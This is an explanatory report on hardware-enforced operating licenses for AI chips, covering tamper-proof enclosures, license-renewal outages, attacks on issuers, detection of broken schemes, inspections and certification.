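A protection's value as evidence of tampering depends partly on whether inspectors can see it. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes one of the company's small security modules, whose electronics are embedded in epoxy. Entrust counts the epoxy as tamper-resistant but not tamper-evident, because the outer case hides it from inspectors. A seal on the case provides the evidence of tampering instead.

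Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough when the aim is to verify what a chip has already done. An agreement about what chips may do in future needs a device that responds to tampering. A license needs one too, since a broken seal does not stop a chip from running.

The US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140, has four levels, and the highest requires a device to detect and respond to physical attack. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four devices on sale, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had that rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, but their makers reveal little about how the protection works. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, and say the cost of breaking each additional device is hard to estimate.

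The cost of tampering with each chip matters more than whether a state can do it once. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centers, which show that skilled work on one card at a time can be a viable business. Opening a sealed enclosure is probably closer to that kind of work than editing circuits a few nanometers wide, so an enclosure could quickly lose its value as protection if attackers found a reliable way in.

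A fine conducting mesh in an enclosure's walls can detect an opening, because cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another method, in which a transmitter and receiver record how radio waves travel around the inside of a computer and raise an alarm if the pattern changes. According to Petrie and Aarne, the published tests had used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) questions the original assumption that an attacker could not predict how tampering would affect the signal, since a determined attacker might copy or simulate the setting. An owner with thousands of identical machines would be well placed to do that.

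The walls can also serve as a physical unclonable function, so that damaging them destroys the device's key even without a battery. But Petrie and Aarne warn that regenerating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using the walls to produce the key at startup and then switching the same circuits to constant monitoring.

### Heat and repairs

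Engineers have not tested existing tamper protections extensively on high-performance AI chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any protective enclosure must let that heat out.

If the protective layer sits between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. The alternative is to enclose the cooler too, which means letting air or liquid through the walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam, which would block any straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would have to cross the walls.

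An enclosure that destroys its contents when opened also prevents repairs. Suppose 5 percent of AI chips need a repair each year, and ordinary repairs would save all of them. If each chip has its own enclosure, a data center with 10,000 chips worth $40,000 each would write off $20 million worth of chips a year. If each enclosure holds a server with eight chips, about a third of the enclosures would contain a faulty chip within a year. If each holds a rack of 72 chips, about 97 percent would.

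Larger enclosures are easier to build because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. A manufacturer could include spare chips and let the machine work around broken ones. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, which connect the chips through central switches, than in Google's systems, where chips pass data to their neighbors. But an attacker who opens a larger enclosure gets more chips, and a false alarm would destroy more of them.

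### What people have built

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) still describes chips that need an operating license as a proposal. In April, Ansari rated both the security blocks and the sealed design as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

Petrie's blocks are only a design. The size estimates come from circuits that other engineers have published, and Petrie does not report building or simulating a complete block. Building a prototype of one block would be a modest project, but only a chipmaker could test whether thousands of them would fit into a real AI chip without slowing it down.

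Builders have made more progress on parts of the sealed design, though mostly at the level of demonstrations:

- Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which could help to check what work the chip is doing.
- A team listed by PL Network says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware that could enforce export controls, and has raised seed funding.
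- TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, says its product prevents changes to a chip even at the nanometer scale. The claim comes from a recruitment notice by jonathan h, which also sought engineers to design and prototype the hardware.

None of these is an independent test of a complete sealed accelerator, with its cooling running, against a skilled attacker. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but warned that early ones might have to compromise on security and that high physical security could take several years. Petrie and Aarne had aimed for large-scale deployment in 2027, which now looks out of reach.

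*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, calls for a publicly backed research program to develop the technology. Outside developers could make some progress without NVIDIA. Petrie and Aarne think a replacement network card is a promising place for the guarantee processor, since Amazon already fits its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-chip systems. The card would control traffic between servers, but GPUs in the same server could still exchange data over their own links. An owner could also separate an added card from the GPU more easily than a circuit built into the GPU.

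## Renewing licenses without stopping lawful users

If the halt works as designed, a chip stops whenever no new license arrives. The issuer's server may have crashed or come under attack, or the issuer may have refused to renew the license, but nothing inside the chip shows which. Any extra running time that keeps a lawful owner's chip working through a crash therefore also lets a smuggler keep using a chip after the issuer refuses to renew its license.

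### Outages that began with a date

Companies have repeatedly disabled their customers' equipment by overlooking an expiration date. At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in network software that Ericsson supplied to the British mobile operator O2, and the software failed. The failure disrupted service for all 25 million of O2's direct customers for almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK regulator Ofcom. Smaller operators that use O2's network also went down, bringing the British total to about 32 million subscribers. The same fault also caused outages in Japan, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*.

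O2's crisis team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a repair took about 12 hours because the cause was so unusual. Service then returned in stages so that traffic would not overload the network. Ofcom found that O2 had met its obligations. Ericsson had written the certificate permanently into its software without warning O2 of the risk, and O2's acceptance tests were not designed to catch such a mistake. The owner of a licensed AI chip would be in much the same position, since the date that stops the chip could be in code that only the chipmaker can read.

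Mozilla's Firefox browser accepts add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if Mozilla has signed them. On May 4, 2019, the certificate behind nearly all of those signatures expired, and most add-ons stopped working for millions of users, even though Mozilla had a replacement certificate ready. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) traces the failure to assumptions that Mozilla's teams had never compared. The staff who ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. It did ignore the date on one kind, but it checked the date on the kind that expired, and nobody had tested for that.

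The repair took almost nine hours to ship and another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users, according to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019). Part of the delay came from good security practice, because Mozilla kept its most important key offline in a hardware security module and an engineer had to drive to it before anyone could make a new certificate. The team then got the certificate slightly wrong a few times, and each attempt took an hour or two to test.

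Firefox checks add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so the failure spread gradually. Mozilla had time to send an instruction that suppressed the check in browsers that had not yet run it. A license issuer could likewise stagger renewals over the day, so that a bad batch of licenses would reach only a few data centers before someone noticed. It should stagger them by data center rather than by chip, because a large training run stops when any one of its chips does.

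Chromecasts, Google's plug-in devices for streaming video and music, took longer to repair. On March 9, 2025, a ten-year certificate expired in two older models, and owners saw a message that their device was "untrusted" (Cluley 2025, *Chromecast chaos*). Google (2025) announced on March 17 that it had fixed the problem, but owners who had reset their devices to factory settings had to wait up to three days more. Many had reset them because that is the usual remedy for a faulty gadget, and one complained that Google's own troubleshooting guide recommended it. Google did not say in its updates how many devices had failed.

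The fault closest to a license check occurred at VMware, whose software lets one server run many virtual machines. In 2008 the company released an update that still contained a time limit meant for test versions. On August 12, customers who had installed it could not start virtual machines, according to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008). VMware released a temporary patch the next day and a full repair on August 14. *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* (Ferguson, 2008) reported that the number of affected customers was unclear and that VMware then removed such time limits from its maintenance releases for businesses.

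VMware said in its notice that its code had no licensing back door that it could open in an emergency. The stopgap was to set the server's clock back, which could disrupt databases and mail servers. Changing the date on their phones also partly worked for some Chromecast owners. A licensed AI chip with a protected clock would not allow this, because the protection that stops cheats from changing the date would also stop lawful owners in an emergency.

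Spare licenses would not have helped in any of these cases, because a faulty check rejects valid licenses too. The chipmaker has to find such faults before release. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend running some test machines with their clocks set to future dates. A halted chip must also be able to accept new firmware, because Mozilla and Google could repair their products only by sending them an update. The public keys wired into Petrie's 2025 design have no expiry date, so they can't fail the way the Chromecast certificate did.

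### Attacks on the issuer

In early 2010 the game publisher Ubisoft began requiring players of some PC games to stay connected to its servers. Attackers brought those servers down one weekend that March, according to Game Developer, and some European players could not start games they had bought. The Escapist reported that, according to Ubisoft, service was limited from 2:30 to 9 p.m. Paris time, 95 percent of players noticed nothing and nobody already in a game lost their session. Ubisoft had reason to play down the damage. Shacknews' *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some* recorded a second attack soon afterwards.

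If attackers took the license issuer offline, an AI chip with allowance left would keep working until the allowance ran out. In Petrie's 2024 design, owners can also store licenses in advance, so a short attack on the issuer would not stop their chips.

The 2025 design is more exposed because every allowance resets to zero when the power goes off. After a blackout at a data center with 100,000 chips and 1,000 security blocks per chip, the issuer would have to sign 100 million licenses before normal work could resume. A fast commercial module, which produces about 20,000 signatures a second, would need 83 minutes. If a regional blackout restarted a million chips, one module would need about 14 hours. An issuer with only enough equipment for an ordinary day would fall behind while its customers waited to resume work, and an attacker could flood its servers at the same time.

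The blackout might also take the network down. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time for repairs, and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Petrie estimates that a chip sends about 10 kilobytes of nonces per renewal, so 100,000 chips would produce one gigabyte. The returned signatures would take about 6.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

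Destroying the issuer's signing keys would do far more damage than flooding its servers. If no copy survived, chips with the matching public key in their wiring would use up their allowances and never run again. Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, certified security modules and strict control over who can enter the buildings. Each backup protects against loss but gives thieves another target. Threshold signing eases this conflict because the issuer can lose one share of a key and still sign.

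Backups also take time to bring into use, as Mozilla's engineer found. If the issuer needed four days to retrieve a key from a distant vault and test it, and chips held only three days of allowance, every chip would stop for at least a day even though the backup worked. The issuer should therefore rehearse the recovery and set the minimum allowance longer than the rehearsal takes.

### One halted chip in a training run

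In most large training runs, thousands of chips each calculate part of a model update, then exchange results before any can start the next step. If one chip halts, the rest wait for it.

If 100,000 chips renew their licenses every day, they make 36.5 million renewals a year. If one renewal in a million fails, about 36 chips halt each year. When the chips work separately, for example on answering users' questions, each failure idles one chip and hardly anyone notices. But a single failure idles all 100,000 if they are working together on one training run. If it takes half an hour to swap out the chip and resume from the last saved copy of the model, 36 halts would stop the run for about 18 hours a year, a loss of 1.8 million chip-hours.

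| Chance that a renewal fails | Halts per year | Share of the year that a single run loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 4 | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 36 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 365 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,650 | 21% |

A loss of 0.2 percent is tolerable, since Meta's much smaller Llama 3 cluster stopped almost nine times a day for ordinary reasons. But the failure rate has to be per chip, not per block. If each of a chip's 1,000 blocks renews separately twice a day, the fleet makes 73 billion renewals a year, and one failure in a million would halt about 200 chips a day. Getting back to 36 halts a year would require each block's renewal to fail only once in two billion attempts.

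Retries can keep random faults from stopping lawful users. If each attempt fails independently once in 1,000 times, a chip with time for three attempts will fail to renew only once in a billion times. Retries don't help when the failures share a cause, such as the issuer being offline or its software rejecting a valid request. With enough time to retry, the owner's remaining risk therefore comes mainly from faults that hit every chip at once.

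### False alarms and faulty parts

Tamper sensors can also stop a lawful user's chip by mistake. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alarms could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once in 100 years, a fleet of 100,000 chips in separate enclosures would have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed a $40,000 chip, the owner would lose $40 million a year.

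A milder response would only cancel the chip's allowance, as Petrie suggests for circuits that detect interference with the power supply. The owner could then load a new license and carry on. If each alarm stopped a single training run for half an hour, 1,000 alarms in a year would still stop it for almost 6 percent of that year.

Reducing false alarms to one per chip every 10,000 years would bring the total down to ten a year, but a manufacturer would struggle to prove that it had achieved this rate. To be 95 percent confident, it would need about 30,000 device-years of testing without a false alarm, such as 30,000 enclosures running for a year. Sealed accelerators exist only as prototypes, so the first large customers would in effect be doing the testing.

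The security blocks could also break. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in them could prevent lawful use, and expects the usual methods for testing chip components to deal with this. Each block must be very reliable because a chip has thousands of them. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, a chip with 1,000 blocks would have a 0.1 percent chance of at least one failure, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1 percent chance. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, about 100 would have at least one failed block in the first case and about 1,000 in the second.

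The chipmaker could let a chip work around a few dead blocks, much as it already sells chips with some faulty cores switched off. But an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat. Petrie leaves open how many dead blocks a chip should tolerate, and testing a real chip may be the only way to find out.

### How long a chip should run without the issuer

An issuer can protect lawful owners from its own outages by renewing a license early, while the chip still has allowance left, or by granting a grace period, during which the chip keeps running after its license has ended. Both methods also delay the effect of a decision to withhold licenses.

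How long a chip can run after renewals stop depends on its full allowance and the time between renewals. Suppose a chip renews daily, and each renewal refills its allowance to seven days. If an outage begins just before a renewal is due, the chip has six days left, so it can keep running through any outage of up to six days. If the issuer decides to cut the owner off just after a renewal, the chip runs for seven more days. A grace period adds its length to both figures.

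| Full allowance | Time between renewals | Grace period | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after the issuer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | None | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | 6 days | None | 1 day | 7 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | None | 6 days | 7 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 9 days | 10 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | None | 23 days | 30 days |

The second and third rows show that frequent renewal is the protection with the smallest drawbacks. Renewing daily instead of every six days lets chips survive an outage six times as long, without helping a barred owner. To prevent stockpiling, each renewal must refill the allowance rather than add to it. In designs that burn a fuse for each license, frequent renewal uses up the fuses sooner.

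A larger allowance would keep chips running just as well as a grace period. The advantage of a grace period is that the chip's software can report that the license has ended and the grace period has begun, so an operator can find out what went wrong before anything stops. An alert when a normal renewal fails would give the same warning without the extra days.

Six days would have covered the attack on Ubisoft many times over. It would probably cover the loss of a network link or a data center, but perhaps not a serious breach that forced the issuer to rebuild its systems. But a cluster of 100,000 chips can do 16.8 million chip-hours of work in seven days, about six times what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model. The issuer therefore has the most reason to keep allowances short for the largest clusters, where an accidental halt also costs the most.

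An issuer could also give a separate body, which runs its own equipment, a key that signs only short emergency extensions, perhaps seven days per chip per year. Lawful owners could then get extensions from that body if the main issuer failed. The body would need its own copy of the list of approved chips, since otherwise a barred owner could get an extension by claiming an outage. A thief who took the key could still extend any chip's license, but only by seven days a year.

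### The dispute over kill switches

Lawful owners must also consider that the issuer may stop their chips on purpose. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, which the company had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technology in NVIDIA's chips, according to TRT World (2025). The regulator also noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely, Fortune (2025) reported.

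Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 had a remote shutdown feature. Within two weeks, though, Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. They may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so fear of a shutdown may not have driven the decision. Still, the episode shows that a proposal in Washington can cost an American company sales before anyone builds the mechanism.

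In its blog post that August, NVIDIA argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It wrote that governments and companies had worked together to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws from processors and should not now add a weakness deliberately. It rejected the comparison with remote-wipe features on phones, because those are optional software under the user's control, whereas a hardware switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It also listed uses of its GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and warned of lasting damage to trust in American technology.

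Some of this does not apply to a time-limited license. CNAS argued in 2024 that operating licenses require neither secret monitoring nor back doors. The buyer would know about the license, and the chip would not need a network connection, so a hacker would have no remote command to send. CNAS also aimed its proposal mainly at data center AI chips, which excludes most of the devices on NVIDIA's list. Hospitals and transport systems may still depend on data center chips through online services.

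NVIDIA's arguments about permanence and trust are stronger. A flaw in a hardwired license check would stay in every chip sold, as flaws in unchangeable startup code have. Buyers who knew about the license would still depend on it. A country that had built its public services on licensed chips would need the issuer's approval every week, even during a dispute with the issuer's government.

Ansari considers this political objection to remote shutdown more serious than the technical ones. A few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would gain leverage that importing countries could not match. Ansari points out that international nuclear inspectors cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Fear of remote shutdown could also weaken the scheme. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's development of its own technology. The rival's chips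 would not need a US license.

Proponents have offered several replies, including shared control, so that no single government could stop another country's chips. If any two of five governments could approve a license, four would have to refuse together to cut off a buyer. However, any two could also keep renewing a barred buyer's licenses. Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative, with no prototype and no agreed way to choose the governments or to handle one that fails to respond. A failure to respond matters because a missing approval has the same effect on the chip as a refusal.

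Publishing the design would also help to answer the charge of hidden functions, and proponents of a sealed guarantee processor already plan to do so. Ansari notes that they recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security components. Buyers would still have to confirm that the chips they received matched the published design, and publishing it would not stop an issuer from openly refusing to sign licenses.

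Petrie concedes that sending about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of each chip may worry owners, especially those who keep their data centers off the internet to protect secrets. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so an owner could not tell whether a chip was leaking something. With Petrie's alternative blocks, which build each nonce from a fixed ID and a counter, the owner could predict the next nonce and refuse to pass on anything else, though each license would use up a fuse.

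Slowing a chip when its license is not renewed, as in RAND's 2024 version, would harm lawful users less than stopping it. Even at 1 percent of normal speed, 10,000 chips might be enough for a hospital network's most urgent work. But slowing chips would still disrupt a training run, because chips at full speed would have to wait for any that had slowed down.

The slowdown could also be gradual. If a chip ran at half speed on the first day after its license ended, a quarter on the second and so on, the owner would have six days of warning before it fell below 1 percent. The extra work would always total less than one day's work at normal speed. A smuggler would gain very little from this, but a government refused a renewal would have six days to negotiate or move its essential services to other machines.

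## Detecting a broken scheme and recovering from it

If a chip stops requesting licenses after the issuer cuts it off, the scheme may have worked, or the owner may have removed the license check and kept the chip running. The issuer receives no requests in either case, so it needs other evidence to tell which happened, and most of that evidence can also have an innocent explanation.

### Signs of a break

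A missing license request is the strongest sign of a problem when the owner says the chip is working. If a data center reports 10,000 chips in daily use and only 8,000 request licenses, something is wrong with the other 2,000 or with the report. Some chips will stop requesting licenses for ordinary reasons. If 5 percent need repair each year, that would account for about 500 of the 10,000. An issuer could ask to see each dead chip before closing its record, since otherwise the easiest way for an owner to hide a sold or unlocked chip would be to say it broke.

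New chips also send no license requests while they are in their boxes, because they don't need licenses yet. Jensen Huang told senators that computers containing NVIDIA's chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A license request for a supposedly boxed chip would contradict the claim that it is still in its box. A careful owner who had defeated the check would avoid these signs by continuing to request licenses as usual.

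Two devices with the same identity would suggest that someone had copied a chip's private key. The issuer might see both respond at the same time, or notice that their histories conflict. Suppose a chip's restart counter reads 12 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. The counter is designed never to go down, so either someone has defeated it or two devices are using the same identity. If the original chip is abroad and never reports, though, the issuer sees only one device and no conflict.

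A license missing from the issuer's records would point to a stolen signing key or a dishonest employee. The issuer can spot one only if it learns which licenses the chips are using. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that chips keep activity logs for inspectors to analyze. If those logs included license numbers, an inspector could check them against the issuer's records, and even one number without a match would be an emergency.

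Inventories should start at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the inspection of chip factories, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. Every chip that leaves should then be accounted for as in use, in storage or destroyed. Tracking chips gets harder after the first sale. Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", well beyond a chipmaker's own records.

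Evidence of a broken scheme has to come from outside a site if inspectors can't enter it. The price of smuggled chips could help, since a chip that will stop within weeks should be worth little. If licensed chips sold on the black market for nearly as much as unlicensed ones, buyers would evidently expect to keep them running. Large sites also use a lot of power (ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts before cooling), and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

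### Why the chips' own reports cannot settle the question

An issuer that suspects a break can't rely on new attestation reports if the owner may have extracted the chip's private key. A valid report proves only that the signer has the key, so the owner could have signed it and its contents could be false. Requesting another report with a new nonce doesn't help, because an owner with the key can sign a false report that includes the new nonce.

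Older reports also become doubtful, since the issuer rarely knows when a key was stolen. After the TEE.fail attack on server enclaves, Elod, a customer evaluating Intel's technology, asked on the company's forum how to restore trust in a processor whose key had leaked (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Elod pointed out that a thief could have taken the key from a secondhand processor months or years before its new owner installed it. The question had no reply as of November 2025.

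Sakurai notes that security updates change the keys that sign enclave reports. This restores trust if the update also fixes the vulnerability that exposed the old key. If the owner stole that key through a physical attack on a hardware weakness, they can steal the new one the same way.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes certificates that record how someone built and tested a piece of software. If a vendor withdraws trust from the version of the platform that issued them, the certificates fail, but they can be replaced by running the same job again on a repaired machine. A license issuer can measure how a chip behaves from now on, but it can't find out how many hours the chip worked last year by running anything again.

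### How many chips to inspect

Physical inspection doesn't depend on the chip's keys, and it doesn't have to cover every chip. Suppose an owner has altered 100 of 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. Each chip they pick has about a 99 percent chance of being untouched. The chance that all 300 are untouched is about 0.99^300, or just under 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip.

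| Chips examined, out of 10,000 | 10 altered | 100 altered | 2,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% | 14% | 96% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The right-hand column matters most for AI training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips, and examining only 15 would probably catch an owner who altered that many. If the examination destroyed those 15 chips, it would cost $600,000 at $40,000 each. Catching an owner who altered only ten chips is much harder, but ten chips are of little use for training a large model.

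All of these figures assume that examiners recognize every altered chip they pick. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95 to about 78 percent. If they recognize one in ten, it falls to about 26 percent. A software break may leave nothing to find, because the owner could restore the genuine firmware before the visit. Sampling therefore works best against the slow physical attacks that matter least for a large fleet, and worst against a class break in software.

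Seals could make alterations easier to see. *Verification methods* describes the numbered seals that international nuclear inspectors use, which show on a later visit whether anyone has disturbed the equipment. Petrie and Aarne say people could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips without being noticed. Most data centers already have cameras, which would help.

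### Short notice and missing chips

Inspecting a sample of chips is reliable only if the list and the building it is drawn from are genuine. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting American AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the conspirators filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas before an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They later set up some of the replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection, after using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

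An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found that everything matched, but switching on the servers would have exposed the replicas. Inspectors should also connect a chip to their own equipment, away from the owner's network, so that a replica can't pass the test to the real chip in another country. That check would still fail if the owner had copied the chip's key into a working stand-in, so some chips need a physical examination as well.

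Inspections at short notice would give an owner less time to prepare a warehouse like that. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends randomly timed visits at short notice, with inspectors naming the chips they want to see by their unique numbers. It also recommends using video surveillance, interviews and tips from insiders. If an owner can't produce a named chip within a few hours, the issuer should treat it as missing. Otherwise, owners could evade any inspection by claiming that the chip is at another site.

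Owners may also refuse inspections. Huang said that when NVIDIA checked its shipments to Megaspeed, a customer the Justice Department is now investigating, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". NVIDIA has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but its general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The list blocks new purchases but doesn't affect chips the customer already has. A license issuer could also stop renewing the licenses on those chips, which is an advantage as long as the license check still works.

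Inspections are even more limited in countries that don't admit inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the conditions attached to exports of NVIDIA's H200 were difficult to audit and enforce once the chips were in China.

### How long enclave repairs take

Intel has the most detailed public record of restoring trust in security hardware. When it finds a flaw in its enclaves, it releases a fix and then changes the reference data that customers use to judge attestation reports, so that machines without the fix fail the check. Intel calls this a recovery. Its *Platform Security Guidance* lists five between February 2024 and February 2026, so an issuer relying on similar hardware should expect to carry out a recovery about twice a year.

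Some fixes take effect while the machine is running. Others need a full power-off and new startup firmware, which the owner has to get from the computer's maker. Intel's default check doesn't require a fix until 12 months after its release, although customers can choose to require it at once. Anyone using the default will therefore accept machines without the February 2026 fixes until February 10, 2027. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post on Intel's forum, the moderator Scott_R_Intel says the policy is meant to give customers choice and flexibility.

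In 2022, Intel planned to start enforcing one set of updates on July 19, but the updates caused problems on some products. Intel postponed enforcement by up to nine months, hoping to start no later than April 18, 2023. In the May 2025 recovery, its check required a heavier update than some processors needed, so machines that already had an adequate fix got a worse result than they should have. Intel scheduled a correction for early August. If a license had depended on that result, lawful chips could have stopped working for almost three months.

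Fixing a flaw can take much longer than finding its cause. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) reports that its researchers told Intel about the leaking security module on February 1, 2019. By February 12, Intel had traced the problem to an outdated cryptographic library, but the firmware update came out nine months later, on November 12. An owner of AI chips who learned of such a flaw early would have had those nine months to exploit it.

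Intel also stops looking for flaws in a processor when its servicing period ends, and the processor can then no longer get a good attestation result. An AI chip may keep working long after its support ends. The license issuer would then have to either refuse licenses to lawful owners of working chips or license hardware that nobody checks for flaws anymore.

### What recovery cannot reach

Refusing new licenses to chips that lack an update pressures only owners who need licenses from the issuer. It doesn't affect someone who has removed the license check or has a supply of forged licenses. Taking a compromised chip's number off the approved list has the same weakness.

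Mandatory firmware updates would reach some of these owners, but the chipmaker would have to build in the requirement before the break. If the firmware stopped working unless the owner updated it every three months, a thief who had stolen only the issuer's key could keep chips running for three months at most. The next firmware would contain a new issuer key and reject the forged licenses. This works only if the chipmaker's own signing key is safe. Lawful owners' chips would also stop working if an update failed or came too late.

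The satellite broadcaster DirecTV was in a better position than an AI chipmaker would be when it disabled large numbers of pirates' access cards in January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. It could always reach those cards because the pirates had to keep receiving its signal to watch anything, but an AI chip can work for years without receiving anything from its maker. DirecTV also replaced its paying customers' cards several times, and could then stop supporting the old ones. The cards were cheap and slid out of the receiver, whereas replacing a million AI chips at $40,000 each would cost $40 billion.

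The only way to fix a flaw in a processor's circuitry or key fuses is to replace the processor, because, as Intel notes, nobody can change them after manufacture. Replacement would be cheaper if a separate part did the license check, and Petrie and Aarne describe a plug-in server security module that a data center can swap without changing the motherboard. But the module sits off the main path that data takes to the chip, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

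### New generations and varied designs

Chips lose their value quickly, which limits how long a break matters. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs might take one to four years, and that the flawed generation would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A chipmaker that already had a different check in its next generation would avoid most of the redesign delay.

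Barred buyers would probably keep flawed chips longer because they can't easily replace them. Ansari also lists more efficient algorithms as one of the main threats to controls on computing power, because they let the same chips do more.

Moving to a new generation of chips doesn't fix a broken license check if the new chips inherit the flaw. The unpatchable startup flaw in iPhones from the 4s to the X was present in seven generations of Apple processor. Chipmakers have good reasons to reuse security circuits, such as having already tested them, so an issuer should ask whether the next chip's license check is a new design.

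Variety among chip models is less useful than it sounds, because smugglers would buy whichever model had been broken. Suppose the market is split evenly among four designs, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a class break within five years. The chance that at least one breaks is 59 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single design. A break would expose only a quarter of the chips, but in a market of one million that is 250,000 chips, and smugglers could easily find 10,000 among them.

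Variety inside each chip works better. If an attacker has to defeat two unrelated checks, each with a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 4 percent. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest that three processors from different manufacturers vote on each decision in their sealed design. An attacker would have to defeat two of them, which has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding on the same assumptions, and one faulty processor couldn't stop the chip. These estimates are too optimistic if the checks share software or designers.

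### Testing before the chips are sold

Some flaws are permanent, so it is best to find them before the chips are sold. In 2024 CNAS recommended that the US government set up attack teams and pay rewards for finding flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips.

If an attack team breaks the scheme, it proves that a flaw exists and shows roughly how much exploiting it costs. If the team fails, we learn only that it didn't find a way in with its budget and access. The team should therefore get at least what a dishonest owner would have, including dozens of chips it can ruin, and preferably the design documents too. It should also report what unlocking the hundredth chip would cost, since the cost of the first is a poor guide to the cost of unlocking a fleet.

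Prizes for finding flaws attract people no official team would think to hire. But a flaw that unlocked 10,000 chips would give a barred buyer $400 million worth of hardware, and even Apple's top standard reward for flaws in its products is $2 million. An unclaimed prize might mean the chip is secure, or that someone found a flaw and sold it for more. Prizes for breaking chips already in use can also expose flaws that nobody can repair, so it would be safer to offer them for breaking samples of the next generation.

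To certify a device under FIPS 140-3, the current version of FIPS 140, a laboratory checks it against published requirements. Petrie and Aarne think a similar process could suit their checking processor. The certificate would cover a particular version of the protected part, but not necessarily the meter or the circuit that halts the chip. IBM's 4758 security module had the highest rating under the first version of the standard, but its certificate did not cover the banking program that leaked its keys. Frequent firmware updates would add to the problem, since each one could change what the laboratory had tested.

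Certifying a chip's design also doesn't guarantee that the chips an owner receives match it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* therefore proposes that inspectors evaluate the design for back doors and then check that a few randomly chosen finished chips match it, possibly at several stages of development.

As of December 2026, no attack team, public prize or certification program for license checks on AI accelerators is publicly known. NVIDIA's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is available for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, and NVIDIA has published the code of the part that runs on customers' servers, according to Converge Digest. Customers can check what that program sends, but they can't use it to test how well the GPU protects the key that signs its reports.
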